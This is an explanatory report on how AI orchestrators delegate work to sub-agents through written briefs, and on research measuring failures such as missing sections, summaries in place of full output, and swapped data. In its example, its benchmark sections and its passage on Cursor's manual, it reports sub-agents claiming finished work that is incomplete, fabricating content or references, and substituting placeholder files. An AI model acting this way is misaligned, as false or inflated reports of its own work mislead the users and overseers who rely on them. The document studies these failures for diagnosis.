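# Sub-agents working from written briefs: missing sections, summaries instead of full output, and wrongly sourced data

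## What does a sub-agent receive, and what does it send back?

A sub-agent is an instance of a language model that carries out one part of a larger task for another instance, called the orchestrator (product manuals also use "parent" or "main agent"). The orchestrator splits the task, writes a brief containing the instructions for each part, and assembles the results. The sub-agent replies with a final message, the last text it produces before it stops. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the editor Cursor divide work this way, and developers build research and report-writing tools on the same pattern.

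Most of what can go wrong between an agent and its sub-agent depends on context, the text available to a model instance while it works. Apart from what it learned in training, an instance has only the information in its context, such as the user's request, a file it has opened, or the results of a search. Each instance has its own context, which has a maximum length. Two copies of the same model can therefore work on the same job from very different information.

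### From the request to the merged answer

Claude Code itself decides when to delegate, partly by comparing the request with short descriptions of the available sub-agents, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. ChatGPT users mostly have to ask for delegation, although OpenAI says that at the "Ultra" setting the model hands suitable work to sub-agents unprompted.

Next the orchestrator writes the brief. The user normally doesn't choose its wording. Even when a user picks a particular Claude Code sub-agent by name, the request goes to the orchestrator, which uses it to write the sub-agent's instructions. On Cursor's forum, Kolev, in *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, complained that users can't instruct a sub-agent directly and that this makes complex work unreliable. A reply quoted Cursor's instruction to its orchestrator to "provide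 a highly detailed task description with all necessary context". The instruction is sensible, but it leaves the orchestrator to judge what is necessary.

The sub-agent then starts as a fresh copy of the coding agent, with a new context window and a new prompt, according to Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, it receives its own standing instructions, the brief, the definitions of its tools and, in most cases, the project's CLAUDE.md file, where a team keeps its general rules. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation with the user, search results or standing instructions. The brief is the only way to pass on anything specific to the task, so Anthropic advises developers to include file paths, error messages and earlier decisions in it. Cursor's *Subagents* and LangChain's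 manual for its Deep Agents library describe the same default.

Suppose a user says at the start of a long session that all growth figures should be adjusted for inflation. If the orchestrator leaves this out of the brief, the sub-agent may look up and report unadjusted rates, because it can't tell from its context that anything is missing.

The sub-agent then opens files, runs searches and executes commands, perhaps for dozens of steps. In Claude Code it can also start its own sub-agents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. Each layer adds another brief and another final message.

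When the sub-agent stops, only its final message returns. The searches, the pages it read and the drafts it discarded stay in its own context. LangChain's library passes the text of the last message to the orchestrator unchanged. If the developer has set a schema (a fixed format with named fields), the orchestrator gets data in that format instead. OpenAI has a comparable feature in beta for models from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI tells each sub-agent in built-in instructions that whatever it writes in its "final channel" goes straight to the parent agent.

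The rule has some minor exceptions. Sub-agents in OpenAI's beta can also send messages while they work. A sub-agent with permission to write files can save a long text to disk, which LangChain recommends for large data, but the orchestrator still has to open the file because the text does not enter its context automatically.

Last, the orchestrator merges what it has received into one answer, which can shorten the text a second time or shorten a section that the sub-agent returned in full. Anthropic warns that the orchestrator may summarise a sub-agent's report in its own response, and that developers who want the report word for word must include an instruction saying so.

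### Sub-agents that inherit the conversation

A sub-agent can also start with the orchestrator's conversation in its context. Anthropic calls this kind of sub-agent a fork. It has the same standing instructions, tools, model and message history as its parent. Since version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, the orchestrator can by default start a fork on its own initiative. LangChain offers a fork mode in beta, but if the parent has compacted its history (replaced older parts with a condensed version), the fork gets the compacted version. OpenAI's `fork_turns` setting controls how much of the conversation the orchestrator passes on, and the example in OpenAI's documentation passes all of it.

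"All" also appears to be the default in Codex, which means a sub-agent inherits everything in the parent's context except the parent's reasoning and some records of its tool use. This is based on a forum user's report after having Codex search its own source code, not on a statement by OpenAI, but the documentation for Trellis, a third-party tool for coding agents, gives the same default. In the same forum thread, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, another user compared two machines and found that 360 sub-agents started from a long session had consumed 2.6 times the usage of 352 started from a new one.

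Trellis also describes how inherited context can leave a fork waiting for itself. The parent has a rule to wait for the sub-agents it has started. The fork inherits both the rule and the record of its own launch, so it waits for its own result. More context makes a sub-agent less likely to lack something it needs, but it also brings in instructions that the orchestrator never meant for it.

Forking changes only what the sub-agent receives. As with any other sub-agent, a fork's tool calls stay out of the parent's conversation, and only its final result comes back. An orchestrator that forks a sub-agent to write a long report has no more information about how the sub-agent arrived at its figures than if it had written a brief from scratch.

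### Why divide the work at all?

Sub-agents are deliberately kept separate so that bulky material stays out of the main agent's context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the ideas behind delegation in Codex, describes two related problems with long sessions. In "context pollution", test logs and search results bury the useful information. In "context rot", a model's performance falls as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. In LangChain's example, an orchestrator hands a topic to a sub-agent and gets back one summary, instead of making ten web searches itself and keeping all the results in its context. Cursor designed its two built-in sub-agents, for searching code and for operating a web browser, after analysing conversations that had hit the context limit.

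Another reason to use sub-agents is that they can work in parallel, so a set of independent subtasks takes only as long as the slowest one. Some jobs also benefit when the sub-agent hasn't seen the conversation. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a sub-agent for reviewing finished work because it has not inherited the assumptions behind that work.

The most visible drawback of sub-agents is that they use more tokens, the units of text by which providers meter use. Cursor estimates that five sub-agents running in parallel use roughly five times as many tokens as a single agent. Each sub-agent also needs time to gather its own context, so a small task can take longer with one than without. Anthropic advises against delegating quick fixes, chains in which each step needs the full output of the previous one, and simultaneous edits to the same file. All of this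 comes from companies that sell the products, and whether delegated work is more accurate is a separate question.

The limitation most relevant to missing or wrong output is that the orchestrator and the sub-agent each lack information the other has. The orchestrator has the user's request but not the sources the sub-agent read. If a source labelled a growth rate as a forecast and the sub-agent dropped the label, the orchestrator receives no sign that the rate was a forecast. The sub-agent has the sources, but it can understand the purpose of the work only as far as the brief explains it.

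The manuals also recommend short replies. LangChain tells developers to instruct sub-agents to return summaries instead of raw data, and OpenAI gives similar advice. Summaries work well for searching a large codebase, where the orchestrator needs the location of a function and not the forty files the sub-agent opened to find it. But they are a poor fit for commissioned text, because the orchestrator asked for the full wording.

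### An example: eight sections and twelve countries

This case and its figures are invented. A user wants a report on economic growth in twelve countries, and the orchestrator delegates the writing to one sub-agent. The brief requires eight sections of at least 400 words each: Investment, Trade, Employment, Prices, Public debt, Energy, Migration and Outlook. It also requires a table giving each country's latest annual growth rate, the year and the source.

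The sub-agent reads about thirty web pages and begins its final message by announcing that the report is complete. Five of the six sections that follow exceed 400 words, but the sixth, Energy, has only three sentences: electricity output rose in most of the countries, gas and hydropower supplied most of the increase, and regional differences remain large. The eleven-row table lists growth of 5.1 per cent for Chile and 2.4 per cent for Kenya, the reverse of the figures on the pages the sub-agent opened.

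| The brief required | The final message contains | Failure |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Eight named sections | Six; Public debt and Migration are absent | Omission |
| At least 400 words in each section | Three sentences under Energy | Substitution |
| Twelve countries | Eleven; Uruguay is absent | Omission |
| Each country's own growth rate, with year and source | Chile's rate in Kenya's row, and Kenya's in Chile's | Misattribution |

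An *omission* is a section, row or other item that the brief required but the output lacks. The two missing sections and the missing country are omissions.

*Substitution* means that the output contains a different kind of text from what the brief requested. Under Energy, the brief asked for a full section and the sub-agent supplied a summary. Reporting that the Energy section is finished, without including it, would also be a substitution. A fully detailed section of 350 words would be the right kind of text, though it too would fall below the minimum length.

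*Misattribution* means crediting a claim or value to the wrong source, entity, row or year. In the example, both numbers appear in the sub-agent's sources, but each is matched to the wrong country. Because each row also names its source, the table now cites both Chile's source and Kenya's for a rate that does not appear in it.

Five of the eight sections and nine of the twelve countries that the brief asked for are usable, but the result reads as finished work. The six headings follow one another naturally, and a reader who has not seen the brief has no reason to expect a section on public debt or a twelfth country. The three sentences on energy could come from an author who had little to add. The growth rates of 5.1 and 2.4 per cent are both ordinary, and no cell in the table is blank.

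The orchestrator can find the omissions and the substitution by comparing the output with the brief, which it wrote. To find the swapped rates, it would have to open the source pages again and compare them with the output, because the text of those pages stayed in the sub-agent's context. The user, who receives the merged report, may have neither the brief nor the pages.

The surrounding software does flag some unfinished work. Claude Code marks a sub-agent's output as partial when the sub-agent reaches a preset limit on its number of steps, and it adds a note when a server error cuts the work short. These marks record how the run ended, so if a sub-agent writes six sections and then stops without reaching a limit or hitting an error, its message arrives like any other, unless a software fault loses it on the way back. OpenAI's setup guide for Codex, *Subagents*, describes an experimental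 feature that goes further for tables. It starts one worker per row of an input file and marks a row with an error if its worker exits without reporting a result. Given a file of twelve countries, this feature would have exposed the gap at Uruguay, but it would not have caught a wrong rate, because the worker would still have reported a result.

Cursor's manual describes "a common issue" in which an AI marks a task as done although the work is incomplete or broken, and recommends using a second sub-agent to verify the first one's claims. This is the vendor's impression, and the manual doesn't give a rate. A gap can be easy to fix once the orchestrator notices it. Claude Code can resume most finished sub-agents with their full history, so the orchestrator could ask the same one for Public debt, Migration and Uruguay while the thirty pages are still in its context.

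## How common are these failures, and how have researchers classified them?

Cursor gives only an impression of how often work comes back unfinished, but researchers have published figures for related failures. One study classified failures in multi-agent systems, another classified failures in long research reports, and a Microsoft benchmark measured how much of a document remains intact after a model edits it repeatedly. None of them specifically counted omission, substitution and misattribution, and newer models have since replaced all the leading ones they tested.

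### Failures in systems of several agents

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks in which several model instances work on one task. Each trace is a log of the agents' messages and actions during one run. In two of the frameworks, AppWorld and Magentic-One, a supervising agent directs specialised ones, much as an orchestrator directs sub-agents. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, the agents play roles in a software company, such as programmer and reviewer.

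Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and noted whatever went wrong instead of working from a ready-made list of failures. They stopped when further reading turned up nothing new. From these notes the researchers built a taxonomy called MAST, with 14 failure modes in three categories: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

To test the definitions, three annotators independently labelled the same traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. After three rounds of five traces each, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the whole collection, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels. It found 77 per cent of the failures the humans had marked, and about 83 per cent of its labels matched theirs.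 Human annotators who applied the finished taxonomy to two other frameworks reached a kappa of 0.79.

The modes closest to missing or wrong output have the following shares in the third version of the paper (earlier versions give other figures):

| Failure mode in MAST | What happens | Share of all failures |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Disobeying the task specification | The system breaks a stated requirement or constraint | 11.8% |
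| Task derailment | The agents drift to another objective | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent has information that another needs and does not pass it on | 0.85% |
| Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objectives | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The system skips all or part of a check | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The system checks, but inadequately | 9.1% |

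The largest single mode, at 15.7 per cent, is the needless repetition of steps, which wastes effort but need not damage the result.

In one case of a disobeyed specification, a user asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle without a fixed word bank, and it produced a program with a fixed list of words. In a case of failed verification, a chess program compiled and passed ChatDev's review phases although it had bugs and nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Many of the verifying agents checked only whether code compiled or whether "TODO" comments remained, even when they were prompted to check thoroughly.

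The 0.85 per cent figure for information withholding is a poor estimate of hand-off loss, where the orchestrator has information but leaves it out of the brief, because the label is narrow. Cemri and colleagues point out that information can also go missing when an agent ignores what another told it or loses part of the conversation, and MAST has a separate mode for each.

### Why a share of failures is not a failure rate

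The 14 shares in MAST add up to 100 per cent. The 11.8 per cent for disobeyed specifications is a share of all the failures the annotators labelled. The share of runs that broke their specification may be different, because a single run can contain many failures or none.

The paper's appendix gives counts for some systems, which show how much the share of runs with a given failure can differ from that failure's share of all recorded failures. With the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, ChatDev disobeyed the specification in 35 of 100 runs, which accounted for 12 per cent of the 293 failures the annotator recorded. With the much weaker CodeLlama-7b, ChatDev disobeyed the specification in 76 of 100 runs, but this accounted for only 9.5 per cent of the 801 failures recorded, because other failures had increased even faster.

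The rate of premature termination in multi-agent systems depends on the framework as well as the model. With the same Qwen model, it occurred in 1 of 100 ChatDev runs and 47 of 100 MetaGPT runs.

The paper's one overall failure rate, which covers every cause, ranges from 41 to 86.7 per cent of tasks, depending on the system and the benchmark. A failure label in a trace does not always mean the task failed, since verification failures were also frequent in successful runs.

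The mix of tasks also limits what one can infer about commissioned text. ChatDev, MetaGPT and a framework called AG2 supplied 1,357 of the 1,642 traces, all of them from programming, mathematics or general question answering. No benchmark in the collection requires a long report with prescribed sections, so the failure shares for a task like the twelve-country growth report could be quite different.

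### Can a better design repair them?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how a system is organised, and that better models alone won't remove them. To test this, they changed the design of two systems and kept the model the same.

In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the agents had dealt with all the user's constraints. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only a superior could close a conversation, and told the testing agent to look for edge cases. On 32 programming tasks, success rose from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. It reached 40.6 per cent with a more thorough redesign, which sent work back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmers had satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming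 problems, ChatDev already scored 89.6 per cent, and the same redesign raised this only to 91.5.

The other experiment used AG2 on 200 school mathematics problems, with six repetitions. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a verification section raised accuracy from 84.75 to 89.75 per cent. Splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised it to 85.50 per cent, which could be due to chance (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy by between four and five percentage points.

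I find the ChatDev result encouraging but limited. With 32 tasks, the rise from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent means 13 working programs instead of 8, and 19 still failed. The researchers say that the gains are not substantial and that more comprehensive changes are necessary.

### Failures in research reports

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and then write a long report, so they are a closer match for a sub-agent with a writing brief. Zhang, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 such reports in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* The team, led by researchers at the phone maker OPPO, first built a benchmark called FINDER from 100 existing research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese.

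Seven experts made the short original requests more demanding. For example, a one-line question about why people accept misinformation became a request for a paper of at least 6,000 words, with eight named sections from abstract to references and at least 30 peer-reviewed sources. The experts also wrote checklists, with 419 items in all, that a model uses to judge each report.

The researchers then sorted the failures into a taxonomy called DEFT. Five language models proposed labels, which the team merged into 51 concepts. Human experts then annotated samples and refined the definitions until 14 failure modes remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels agreed well with those of human annotators on the reports of two agents (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, averaged 0.82 and 0.85).

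The most common mode was "strategic content fabrication", at 18.95 per cent of failures. This means inventing plausible methods, data or references. Insufficient gathering of outside information followed with 16.30 per cent. Several other modes come closer to the failures in a delegated report:

- Failure to understand requirements (10.55 per cent)
- Content specification deviation, meaning the wrong style, tone or format (10.73 per cent)
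- Limited analytical scope, where the report covers only part of the subject (0.90 per cent)
- Verification mechanism failure, where the agent doesn't check its sources and the report lacks required citations (8.72 per cent)
- Information integration failure, which includes contradictions and unsupported claims when the agent combines several sources (2.91 per cent)

These too are shares of failures and add up to 100.

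In one published example of substitution, the agent AFM was asked for a ranking table of the top ten research groups in quantum networks. It explained in detail how to produce such a ranking but didn't rank any groups. In an example of omission, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had to design a complete vibration isolation system, covering hardware, structure, manufacturing, control and management, but delivered little beyond the hardware and the choice of sensors.

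A check for missing chapters would not have caught the failure in a Perplexity Deep Research report on corrosion inhibitors. The agent planned 11 chapters based on publication databases, found that it could not access the databases, and filled every chapter with material it had generated itself.

FINDER also gives the share of checklist items that each system's reports satisfied. This ranged from 44.87 per cent for WebThinker to 72.19 per cent for the English version of MiroFlow, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research at 63.01. The remainder is not an omission rate, because many items concern the depth or balance of an analysis, and the experts deliberately added some requirements that the request did not state.

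Citation accuracy, which measures how well citations support the statements attached to them, varied even more: 65.98 per cent for o3 Deep Research, 57.09 for Gemini and 5.25 for Perplexity. These figures are relevant to misattribution, but we can't tell from a low score whether the agent took a true claim from another page or invented one.

One can also recover failure counts from the scores that Zhang and colleagues give each agent. They compute the score S for a category from the number of errors E and the number of tasks D:

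S = D × cos((E / D) × (π / 2))

The score equals D, here 100, when there are no errors, and is zero when there are 100. Solving for E gives 29 errors in the "generation" category for Gemini, 71 for o3 Deep Research and 94 for WebThinker, each over 100 tasks. The highest count is about three times the lowest. The category combines fabrication, deviations from the specified format, redundant text, poor structure and a lack of rigour, so the counts don't show how common any one of the failures covered in this report is.

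### Documents that pass through many edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) instead measured damage to the document directly. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography. Each test begins with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and related files that the model does not need.

Measuring the accuracy of edits normally requires someone to write out the correct result. The researchers avoided this by using edits that a second instruction can undo. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in chronological order. A perfect model would restore the original ledger. A program written for each domain compares the restored document with the original and ignores harmless differences, so it treats 0.2 kg of butter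 as the same as 200 g, but not as the same as 800 g.

Ten such round trips make 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new session in which the model sees the current documents and one written instruction. This resembles a sub-agent's position, except that the instruction is complete.

After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro retained 80.9 per cent of the content, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1 per cent and GPT 5.4 71.5 per cent. These three models lost about 25 per cent on average, compared with about 50 per cent across all 19 models, but 17 of the 19 preserved Python code almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' threshold for readiness, 98 per cent retained after 20 interactions, in only 11 of the 52 domains.

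After a single round trip, the same three models retained between 94.2 and 96.8 per cent. That result is probably a better guide for a sub-agent that performs one job than the 25 per cent figure, which applies to a document that goes back and forth many times without anyone checking it.

The decline was also rarely as slow and even as it looks in the averages. Most of the loss came from occasional round trips in which the score dropped by at least ten points. By the end, 38.1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55.2 per cent of GPT 5.4's had had at least one such drop.

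#### Deleted or altered?

Laban and colleagues separated missing content (deletion) from content that is present but wrong (corruption) by counting elements such as ledger entries or ingredients. If a table of twelve countries comes back with eleven rows and a similarity score of 0.80, coverage is 11/12, or about 0.92. The missing 0.08 counts as deletion, and the 0.12 gap between coverage and the similarity score counts as corruption.

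By this method, deletion accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the damage for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. A separate analysis that labelled individual failures found a smaller difference in the same direction, with deletions making up 43 per cent of failures for GPT-4o and 28 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus. The stronger models mostly kept the rows but got something in them wrong, and counting rows would not catch those errors.

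Some of the loss that this method counts as corruption may be omission, though. If a model drops Uruguay and adds a country that nobody requested, there are still twelve rows, so the method counts the whole loss as corruption.

A further check bears on omission more directly. GPT 5.4 judged 12,409 individual editing steps and classed 16.7 per cent as partly executed, meaning that the model attempted some aspects of the instruction and not others. This is the nearest thing in any of these studies to a rate of incomplete work. But the researchers drew the sample evenly across models and score levels, good and bad, so ordinary use of a strong model might produce a much lower figure. (Or a higher one for long briefs, since these were single edits.)

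#### Tools, length and irrelevant files

All four GPT models in this experiment did slightly or clearly worse when they had a basic set of tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 per cent and GPT 4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4. The models read two to five times as much input when they used tools. A model that can run code or replace a single line doesn't have to rewrite the whole document, but these models still wrote out whole files more often than they edited them with code.

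Document length had a larger effect. In a separate experiment on five domains, GPT 5.4 retained 91.4 per cent of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 interactions, but only 59.9 per cent for documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing the irrelevant files from the main test raised the model's score from 71.5 to 77.8, which gives some support to keeping a sub-agent's context small.

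#### What the benchmark does not claim

After the paper's title attracted attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* set out the study's limits. DELEGATE-52 is a stress test of whether content survives long chains of edits with little human checking. It does not measure overall capability, task completion, or user satisfaction. The researchers also caution against treating their simple tool setup as representative of commercial systems, which can add verification loops and tools built for specific document types.

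That seems right, though limited. Microsoft sells such systems, and the note gives no measurements of how much damage the additional safeguards prevent.

### Where do omission, substitution and misattribution fit?

The table shows the closest published categories. Percentages are shares of all failures in the respective taxonomy.

| Failure | MAST | DEFT | DELEGATE-52 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Omission | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%); premature termination (6.2%) | Limited analytical scope (0.90%); some failures to understand requirements (10.55%) | Deletion; partly executed edits |
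| Substitution | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%); task derailment (7.4%) | Failure to understand requirements (10.55%); content specification deviation (10.73%) | No category |
| Misattribution | No category | No exact category; nearest are verification mechanism failure (8.72%) and information integration failure (2.91%) | Part of corruption, without a separate count |

Omission, substitution and misattribution match the categories in the two taxonomies only loosely, because the taxonomies mostly sort failures by what the agents did wrong during the run, whereas these three terms describe the finished output. A missing section on public debt could come from an agent that ignored the brief, stopped too early or lost part of its context, and each of these would have a different label in MAST. Conversely, the label "disobeying the task specification" covers both the missing section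 and the Wordle game with its fixed word list. Adding up the percentages in a row of the table would therefore not give an omission rate, or even a reliable share of failures.

Substitution, where a model returns a summary instead of the full output, is the hardest of the three failures to detect in DELEGATE-52. The benchmark excludes irreversible edits such as summarising, so it does not test whether a model summarises only when a summary is acceptable. If a model substituted a summary for a full document, the scoring program would record lost or altered content, but not that the model had delivered the wrong kind of text.

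None of these studies has a category that fits misattribution. MAST's "incorrect verification" covers failed checks but doesn't specify what kind of error they missed. DEFT's most common failure mode, fabrication, covers invented material, but the swapped growth rates for Chile and Kenya are both real. DELEGATE-52 would detect the swap if the correct table had been its starting document, but a sub-agent that compiles a new table from web pages has no original to compare it with.

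## How much goes wrong in the brief itself?

A sub-agent can follow its brief exactly and still return the wrong result if the orchestrator left out necessary information or included false information. A sub-agent that lacks a file or a name may notice and ask for it, but it has little reason to doubt a false detail that looks like any other instruction. Four studies from 2026 address these faults, but only two examined the wording of briefs closely enough to produce counts.

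### Details that the orchestrator leaves out

Hand-off loss is hard to measure because it requires knowing what information the orchestrator had, what it wrote in the brief and what the sub-agent needed. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where all three are on record. The benchmark tests whether a language model can build a working AI agent for a business, such as one that searches customer documents for breaches of company policy. The orchestrator interviews a simulated customer, explores the company's systems and delegates the programming to a sub-agent. Each call to the sub-agent starts a new conversation, in which it sees only what the orchestrator has written.

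The finished program receives its documents in a fixed format, with the content in a field named `file_data`. The orchestrator has this name in its standing instructions, which also tell it to "include relevant context" when it delegates, but not to copy the format word for word. In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 told the sub-agent only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed the field names `content`, `data` and `b64`, all wrong, so the program never read the contract it was supposed to review and scored 0.37 out of 1. A sibling build, whose brief mentioned decoding the file data, scored 0.50.

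The researchers then checked all 292 builds that contained code, from seven models, for errors in the input and output formats. They assigned each error to one of three causes:

- *Hand-off loss*: the orchestrator had the field name, but none of its briefs contained it.
- *Elicitation gap*: the orchestrator never obtained the name, for example because it did not ask the customer.
- *Implementation error*: the sub-agent received the name and still got it wrong.

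Hand-off loss affected 29 of the 292 builds, or 9.9 per cent. All 29 cases involved attached documents, which only three of the seven tasks have. Among the 126 builds for those three tasks, the rate was 23.0 per cent. The policy task, which the researchers call compliance review, accounted for 24 of the 29, probably because its specification had no separate section on the input format. The customer-call task's specification included an instruction for the orchestrator to decode `file_data`, and only one of that task's 42 builds lost the name.

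Builds with hand-off loss averaged 0.18 on compliance review, compared with 0.44 for the others. This gap probably overstates the effect of the missing name, because weaker models lost the name more often and may have written worse programs anyway. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 attachment builds each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in 4 builds each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 and GPT-OSS-120B in 8.

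The 9.9 per cent is still a lower bound on hand-off loss. If the orchestrator passed on a field name only after the sub-agent had written the code, the researchers counted that as an implementation error. They chose field names because a name either appears in the code or does not, and they had no way to count other losses, such as a business rule or a customer's answer that the orchestrator left out or paraphrased badly.

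Srivastava and colleagues also ran three of the models in Claude Code or Codex, where the same agent can read the format from a file and write the code. Each of the three read the attachments in all 18 of its builds. The researchers now plan to give their own sub-agent the specification as a file.

Better hand-offs would not close the elicitation gap, because an orchestrator can't pass on requirements it never learned. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65 per cent of the requirements from the simulated customer, more than any other model, while human participants obtained 83 per cent. When the researchers put all the specifications in the task description, the scores of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rose by 6.8 to 19.8 points out of 100. The researchers didn't test whether these gains exceed the normal variation between builds.

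### Briefs without the material, or sent too early

A brief can also leave out the text that the sub-agent is meant to work on. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments and gave them 300 tasks. The eight agents that do operational work share email, calendar, chat and file storage, but access to the main business systems depends on role, so a customer support agent that needs a code change has to ask an engineering agent. A request between these agents works much like a brief, although they are specialists rather than copies of one orchestrator.

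The researchers describe three ways these requests fail. Sometimes the agent doesn't delegate, and either skips the step or attempts it without the necessary tools. In other cases it asks the knowledge-base specialist to create or update an article without including the article's text. In one such run, the specialist asked for the text, and the process ended without an answer.

The third kind of failure is bad timing. A developer agent asked the testing agent to change a file on a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) that did not exist yet. The developer agent created the branch later but never repeated the request. In another run, a developer agent created the testing agent's checklist itself and then asked the testing agent to create it, which failed because the file already existed.

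A request can also arrive with a substitute for the missing material. Instead of fetching the database code from the file named in the task, one developer agent created a file containing only a placeholder comment. Every agent further down the chain then worked from that file.

Yu and colleagues give examples of these failures but no rates. They report that the knowledge-base specialist passed considerably more often when it started the task than when another agent delegated to it, which suggests that the delegated requests contributed to its failures.

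They also point out that strong models often pass more than 80 per cent of the individual roles, while the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed only 62 per cent of tasks. I don't think this gap is good evidence of poor delegation, because a task counts as complete only if every agent passes. If three agents each had an independent 85 per cent chance of passing, all three would pass in only 61 per cent of tasks.

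### Choosing what to delegate

Before writing a brief, the orchestrator has to decide whether to delegate. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this decision on 166 office and research tasks, marking 89 as suitable for sub-agents and 77 as better left to one agent. They then ran eight models from 2026, once as a single agent and once with the option of starting specialised sub-agents.

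| Model | Did not delegate a suitable task | Delegated an unsuitable task | Change in success rate, in points |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | +10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | +4.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | −4.2 |
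| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | −21.7 |

The last column compares each model with itself working alone. Some of the gains have little to do with sub-agents. Kimi K3 did better or more cheaply on 130 tasks when it had the option to delegate, but it didn't delegate in 89 of them. By contrast, the researchers attribute 14 of the 20 tasks Qwen3.8-Max newly solved to delegation. In seven of these, sub-agents checked and repaired the work.

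Across all models, a single agent succeeded and the version with sub-agents failed in 124 cases. More than half of these failures came from "delegated failure propagation", in which failed, corrupted or unchecked work passes from a sub-agent into the final result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this category accounted for 33 of 45 cases. It doesn't separate a bad brief from bad work on a good brief. The closest category to a faulty brief is "misdirected delegation", which includes instructions that drift from the task but also the wrong choice of tool or sub-agent.

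Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a plan, written in advance, that specified which sub-agent should do what and when. The model followed it closely, but even with the work divided well, it succeeded on the delegated tasks about as often as a single agent. It needed fewer steps but cost much more.

### Four ways to answer the same question

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the orchestrator adds something to the brief that the user never said. They used simple questions with several independent parts, such as the release years of five books. No part depends on another, so the questions should be easy to divide. Each model answered them in four set-ups:

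- *No tools*: the model answers from memory.
- *Single agent*: the model searches the web itself.
- *Forced delegation*: an orchestrator has to give each part to a sub-agent, which can search the web.
- *Optional delegation*: the orchestrator may answer a part from memory or give it to a sub-agent.

In the two delegated set-ups, the orchestrator can't search the web and receives only the sub-agents' final answers. Its instructions require each subproblem to be "self-contained". The four models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The orchestrator and its sub-agents always ran on the same model.

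The questions came from four datasets: the publication years of books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received the prize, the launch years of products, and the real growth rates of four countries in a given year. The growth dataset is very similar to the table in the twelve-country example. An answer on growth counted as correct if it was within 0.1 percentage points of the World Bank's figure.

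Each dataset has one part with facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends, and another with facts from after it. The older facts date from 2014 to 2019, or 2021 for products, and the newer from 2025 and 2026. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over models and datasets.

| Set-up | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
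| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Delegation made little difference on average for older facts, but it lowered scores by about ten percentage points for newer facts, which the models could hardly ever answer from memory. Tighter search limits can't explain the drop. For a question about four countries, a single agent could make 8 searches and open 12 pages, while an orchestrator could send 8 briefs to sub-agents that could each make 2 searches and open 3 pages, twice as many in total.

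The averages don't show how much the models differed. Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse than a single agent in 21 and better in 10, while optional delegation did worse in 22 and better in 7. GPT-5 lost the most. On questions about 2025 growth rates, its score fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 with forced delegation and 0.43 with optional delegation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on the same questions, and Qwen did better with forced delegation in 6 of its 8 combinations.

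Optional delegation has its own risk, because the orchestrator may wrongly decide that it can answer without looking something up. Orchestrators answered 21 per cent of items from memory. In one case, gpt-oss-120b recalled 2021 as the year of *The Room on Rue Amélie*. Under forced delegation, it looked the book up and got the correct year, 2018.

### A novel that became a song

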